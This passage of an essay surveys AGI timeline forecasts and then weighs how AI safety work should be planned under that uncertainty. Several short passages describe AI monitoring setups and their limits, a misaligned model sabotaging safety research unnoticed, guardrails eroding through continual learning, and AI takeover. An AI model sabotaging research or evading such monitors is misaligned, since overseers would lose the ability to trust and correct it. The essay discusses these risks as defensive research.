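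Both sides claim too much. Nobody has tested the 10^33 anchor, because AGI hasn't arrived, so a corrected model that points to 2030 agrees only with current opinion. Reasoning models added something that Cotra's terms didn't measure, but laboratories built them from existing LLMs. Alexander fairly says that they were not the break with deep learning that he had thought Yudkowsky was predicting. Yudkowsky's forecasts are also hard to score. He offered few numbers, the clearest being a half-serious even-odds bet on 2030, and he expected AGI before the 2050s whether or not deep learning got there first.

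He was right that Cotra's model was weakest where it had to represent discoveries nobody had made, but less right that such estimates are worthless, because Cotra correctly identified computing power as the main thing to watch when many researchers would have disagreed.

### Extrapolating abilities

Newer forecasting models try not to use the brain as a reference point at all. The best documented is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Earlier, in April 2025, the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

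The model's first milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a laboratory's whole programming staff. The original version estimated when this would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes with a given success rate. The forecaster has to guess what time horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder, and whether each doubling of the time horizon will take as long as the last. The model then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development.

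This example of the guesses' effect starts from GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 70 minutes at 80% success and assumes 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Horizon needed for an Automated Coder | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | Starting at 4 months, with each doubling 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years of work | 5.7 years away | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| One year of work | 4.9 years away | 3.6 | 2.3 |

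In the last column, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The authors favour a curve of this kind because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When Kokotajlo tried a constant doubling time instead, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder was five years later.

After that milestone, the model tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments, until AI no longer needs human researchers.

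The model assumes that the kinds of discoveries that drove past trends will keep coming, although they get harder to find, and it has no separate term for a new paradigm. Kokotajlo wondered whether to include a yearly chance that a new paradigm would change the slope, but the authors adjusted the results by hand. Lifland moved the median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a shortage of data, and put the 90th percentile at 2085. Kokotajlo kept the same median but made both very early and very late dates more likely.

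Kokotajlo thinks continual learning and data efficiency are the two most plausible gaps in current methods. But he thinks AI might automate most AI research without solving either, for instance by pooling the experience of all the copies in use, and would then soon find any missing paradigm. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether AI's research taste improves along with its coding, and the experiments by Epoch AI and Kirgis's team show that it might not.

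The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) contains most of the published record of its authors' forecast dates for AGI. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than matching a typical person.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
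|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025, more because the forecasters corrected flaws in their model than because of new evidence about AI. In particular, they had not properly allowed for improvements becoming harder to find. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates about a year and a half earlier. METR's time horizons were doubling faster than expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

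In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one using company revenue and the other using how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which made him more confident. But the same people had guessed the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them.

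The model failed a test less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance that this would happen by November. They all now expect AI that makes human researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AGI by their high standard will arrive before 2028.

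The forecasters got their earliest date, February 2027, by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. This is a legitimate way to update, but it relies on a few futures that were very unlikely under the model, and the forecasters couldn't determine why the model had been wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecast also depends largely on one estimate, for which METR considered any value from 1.3 to 3 unsurprising.

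A detailed scenario at least lets readers find errors early, which they could not do with a median forecast of 2052. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

### Multiplying many steps

Some forecasters reach a very low probability by listing everything that has to happen and multiplying. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in a 2023 essay, where they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at under 1%. Their ten probabilities were:

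- 60% that researchers find the necessary algorithms
- 40% that AGI can learn faster than humans
- 16% that running it becomes cheap enough
- 60% for cheap, capable robots
- 46% for a huge expansion of chips and power
- 70% for avoiding derailment by regulation
- 90% for avoiding delays caused by AI itself
- 70% for avoiding derailment by war
- 90% for avoiding derailment by pandemics
- 95% for avoiding derailment by an economic depression

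The product is 0.4%, partly because of a demanding definition that includes doing physical work cheaply on a large scale. Leaving out the factors for robots and for the expansion of chips and power raises it to 1.4%.

The usual objection is that the steps are correlated. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with a 60% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6%. But suppose the forecaster doesn't know whether the problem is easy, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 30% chance. If the two are equally likely, each step on its own still has a 60% chance, but the chance of completing all ten is 17%. Each success is evidence that the problem is easy, so the chance of completing the next step rises from 60% to 75% after one success, 84% after two and 88% after three.

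Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this, and asked for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones had succeeded. That is mathematically correct but very hard to do by intuition, because at every step the forecaster has to imagine a world in which the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, if AGI algorithms already worked and learned faster than people, the world would probably be spending enormous sums on chips and robots, and AI might be designing both.

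Lists of steps also tend to leave out alternative routes. If every step in the example had a backup with a 40% chance of working when the main route failed, each step's chance would rise to 76%. The chance of completing all ten would then be 6.4%, even if the steps were independent.

In 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. One case proves little, since unlikely things happen, but the estimate left out that surviving the early stages should have raised Trump's odds in the later ones.

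A forecaster can just as easily make the opposite error by listing routes to AGI instead of obstacles. Giving each of ten independent routes a 10% chance yields a 65% chance that at least one works, and adding more routes raises the figure. Breaking a forecast into parts helps to show where people disagree, but the resulting probability depends on whether the forecaster lists obstacles or routes, and on how finely they divide them.

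### Asking the experts

Surveys ask researchers for dates instead of using a model. The largest, by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median date for a 50% chance that unaided machines could outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116.

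Those answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job, and the second milestone should come no later than the first. Respondents instead put it 69 years later, which suggests that many had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording. They also gave different answers when asked for the probability by a given year instead of the year for a given probability. The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. The survey came before reasoning models, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

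More recent forecasts can be checked against events, and most predicted slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Eighteen months is a short test, and people who judge the next benchmark well may still be wrong about when the last few jobs will become automatable.

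### Ignorance widens a forecast in both directions

Many people responded to Cotra's report by pointing out that its inputs were guesses, and concluded that there was nothing to worry about for now. Astral Codex Ten calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the assumption that things will carry on as normal because nobody can be sure of a forecast. Doubts about a forecast of 2052 are no reason to expect AI later than 2052. The guess that turned out to be badly wrong had made the report's date too late.

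Suppose a forecaster's median estimate for AGI is 20 years away, with about a two-thirds chance that it takes between 10 and 40 years. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, there is a 2.3% chance of AGI within five years and the same chance of a wait of more than 80 years. If the forecaster then becomes less sure of the method and widens the two-thirds range to between 5 and 80 years, keeping the median at 20, both chances rise about seven times, to 16%.

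The same rule works differently for a forecast of 2027, because there is hardly any room for AGI to come sooner. Doubts about Lifland's most recent dates therefore mostly add probability to later ones. Someone might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the middle of his group's range, if no essential idea is missing, and only a 2% chance if one is. If they think there is a 30% chance that one is missing, their combined figure is about 36%. To get it below 10%, they would have to be more than 80% sure that one is missing.

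## How should safety work be planned while the answer is unknown?

Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that an essential idea is missing still has to decide what to do now. The decision matters most for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Much of this work is on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended. The right methods may depend on what kind of system AGI turns out to be.

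### If today's methods are enough

If the recipe is known but nobody can explain it, AGI may arrive before anyone can predict how it will behave. Developers would have to find out by testing, and tests can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during early internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. Learning from failures is reasonable while they are small, but as Demski warned, there may be no second try with a much more capable system.

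On the other hand, safety researchers could already study the kind of system that matters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that the most capable AI will keep coming from the current paradigm, and sets out methods that developers could put in place at any time. AI would help people judge whether another AI's actions are good. Developers would train models on cases likely to make them fail, and a monitor that uses little compute would pass the most suspicious outputs to a more careful one. Eventually, aligned models would help align their successors. This last step needs models that really try to help, because a model merely prevented from doing harm might do poor safety research without anyone noticing.

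DeepMind considers two ways its assumption could be wrong. If progress stalls, much of the work will become less relevant, but so will the danger. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of the plans will no longer fit, and DeepMind will have to rethink its approach.

DeepMind also put off some problems that it thought were distant. One is goal drift, in which a system's reasoning changes its concepts so much that its goals change too. In 2025 DeepMind thought models were too poor at learning new things while in use for this to happen soon, and it mentioned ARC-AGI as a test of that skill. It said researchers should watch the skill for signs that the risk was becoming plausible. The skill has since improved enormously, though models' high ARC-AGI scores don't establish that a model could rethink its goals.

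### If an idea is missing

If AGI requires an idea that is still missing, safety researchers would probably have more time. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Eight years of such growth would make it two to six times as large. The delay could be short, though. Alexander points out in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast, and that AI systems will soon help search for new ideas.

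The new systems might also be harder to make safe. Forethought suggests the current paradigm may be unusually safe, because models pretrained on human text gain a deep understanding of human values. A system trained only to win strategy games would not gain that understanding.

Even adding continual learning to LLMs could undermine current safety methods. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many alignment techniques assume a single, unchanging base model. Tests before release assume this too, and *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* adds that developers tune their monitors to the version they released. A model's guardrails could weaken over many sessions of ordinary use. If a developer left dangerous biology out of the training data, the model might later learn it from its users.

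Byrnes is preparing for a bigger change, to brain-like AGI. He expects it to learn by reinforcement, guided by a reward function, the rule that determines what it finds rewarding. In *My AGI safety research*, he imagines its inventors trying out obvious reward functions, switching the system off when it misbehaves and fixing the problem. He thinks this will stop working once the system is powerful enough, and he wants the inventors to find better options in the published literature by then. His two rough ideas are to give the system particular desires directly, such as wanting to follow the law, and to build in something like the social instincts that make people compassionate. He thinks both have severe problems, but he has no better ones. Since nobody can be sure what kind of algorithm will lead to AGI, he wants different researchers to prepare for different kinds, and he says far fewer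 are preparing for the brain-like kind.

Safety work on LLMs could still matter a great deal if the next paradigm is very different, because LLMs may help to invent it. DeepMind warns that a misaligned model could sabotage the research it does. Byrnes expects LLMs to be only useful tools in the search for that paradigm, like programming software, but the proofs of 2026 suggest that he underestimates them.

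### How much warning would there be?

Extra time is less useful if nobody can tell when it is about to end. Byrnes thinks a new paradigm could go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people in two years at most, and perhaps during a single training run.

Byrnes's argument starts from his belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core, so there would be little to add once somebody found it. It also relies on a difference between LLMs and brains. An LLM becomes impressive early by imitating human text, but he thinks imitation makes it hard to go much further. A system that doesn't imitate has to build its abilities from nothing, and few people would notice it until it did something LLMs couldn't. Byrnes argues that by then it would have overcome nearly every obstacle to superhuman ability. He compares it to AlphaZero, which was hard to get to the level of a skilled human player but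 needed little further work to become much better than any human.

Byrnes guesses that the remaining research would take between zero and 30 person-years. Even the upper estimate is only about five weeks' work for 300 people, if they could divide it perfectly. He also guesses that training would need only about one gaming graphics card. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, so rules that depend on watching large data centres would achieve little. Early versions wouldn't help much with safety research either, because a system good enough to contribute could already invent superintelligence with a little more work. Byrnes therefore wants alignment methods and testing procedures to be ready while the new paradigm still looks unimpressive.

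Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objects that a method with a simple core can still take years to develop. He says one could explain the core of modern LLMs in about 30 pages, but turning it into today's models took many years of research. He expects early versions of a new paradigm to be inefficient, run on huge clusters of chips, and automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with LLMs, which would make progress more gradual. Even in Go, he estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

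Byrnes returned to the question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the Transformer itself and finding the right settings for it. He takes this as evidence, though not very strong evidence, that researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do, so a new paradigm would also mature quickly.

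One of his own examples suggests the opposite. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software better adapted to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. Without the cheaper hardware, the improvement was still 100-fold, and it took seven years. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI not to depend on training data, which would remove the factor of 8, and to need so little computing power that experiments would go much faster. He may be right, but he bases these expectations on his theory of the brain, not on the history of LLMs.

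Greenblatt's objection seems stronger, especially for methods that developers could combine with LLMs. But even he expects the transition to take only about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. AI governance took about ten years to grow from one researcher's proposal to a field of hundreds of people. So whichever of them is right, safety work on a new paradigm would have to start before the paradigm looks promising.

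### Which dates to plan for

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argues that funders can spend their money badly even if they all agree on the right forecast. Suppose each funder supports only its top few projects, and all of them favour projects that help if AGI comes within ten years. A project that would help in 30 years then gets nothing. Researchers stop proposing such projects, and funders see no good ones to support. He thinks people who couldn't help within five years should work on something that would pay off in 20 or 50. One slow project he favours is enhancing human intelligence, in the hope that more capable people could solve alignment.

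The philosopher Toby Ord also argued in 2026 for planning across a wide range of dates, because well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. His median date was 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years away. He wants governments to prepare more for an early date, but suspects that safety researchers may already be focusing too much on one.

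Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He saw a one-in-five chance that such powerful AI would come first, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. If it was several times better than the author's other options, it still is. But the AI Futures Project now estimates a 35% to 65% chance of AGI, by its demanding definition, before 2028. If that is right, the book keeps at most 65% of its value.

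Greenblatt agreed with much of this but replied that most people should still focus on early dates, because their work has more influence if AGI comes early. In that case, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger is greater, and researchers can design their work for a world much like the present one. He also expects work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AGI comes late than work aimed at late dates would be if AGI comes early. Some people add that slow projects can wait until it is clear there is time for them. Some can, but a research field takes years to grow whenever it starts.

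Forethought also estimates how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover by AI, and AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The future would be worth about 30% to 50% more with the 2035 date than with 2027, mainly because the earlier transition would be more sudden, which makes it easier for a few people to seize power. It would be worth less with 2045 than with 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. On these figures, and leaving aside how likely each date is, someone should plan for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as in 2035. Forethought thinks experienced researchers probably can. It is less convinced about funders, because money takes time to spend well. Its two authors admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

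Long-term research might help even if AGI comes early. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that AI systems could finish research that people had started, and that even an incomplete theory would help people direct them. Commenters objected that this requires AI that people can trust with the work. One guessed that such research would still be about ten times less useful if AGI came early.

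### A choice between two projects

A small example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose AGI will come at the end of either 2027 or 2035. One project would improve monitoring of current models, and the other would spend several years working out how to align a brain-like system. The table shows how many percentage points each project would lower the chance of catastrophe by.

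| Project | If AGI comes in 2027 | If AGI comes in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring current models | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Aligning a brain-like system | 0 | 0.8 |

If the chance of the early date is *p*, then

expected benefit of monitoring = 1.0 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

expected benefit of the brain-like project = 0.8 × (1 − p)

The two projects are equal when *p* is 37.5%. For the person at the end of the last section, who gave AGI a 36% chance of arriving before 2028, they are almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.51 points. Changing the other assumptions moves the break-even point.

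| Change to the example | Monitoring is better if the chance of 2027 is above |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| Monitoring is worth 0.5 points in 2035, because more of it carries over | 23% |
| Monitoring is worth nothing in 2035 | 44% |
| AI researchers finish part of the brain-like project, making it worth 0.2 points in 2027 | 43% |
| Avoiding catastrophe is worth 1.5 times as much in 2035 | 47% |

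Two people who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about which safety work to do, because they disagree about what is missing. Much of the work on current models should carry over if AGI will be an LLM with better memory, but much less will if it will be something like Byrnes's brain-like system.

The best use of a funder's money also depends on how much others are already spending on each project. Suppose *p* is 50%, so that the first million dollars is worth 0.6 points if spent on monitoring and 0.4 if spent on the brain-like project, and each further million on the same project achieves half as much as the one before. If ten funders each put a million into monitoring because it ranks first, they achieve about 1.2 points in total. If five of them switched to the brain-like project, the total would be about 1.9, because the sixth million for monitoring adds less than 0.02 points,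 while the first million for the brain-like project adds 0.4.
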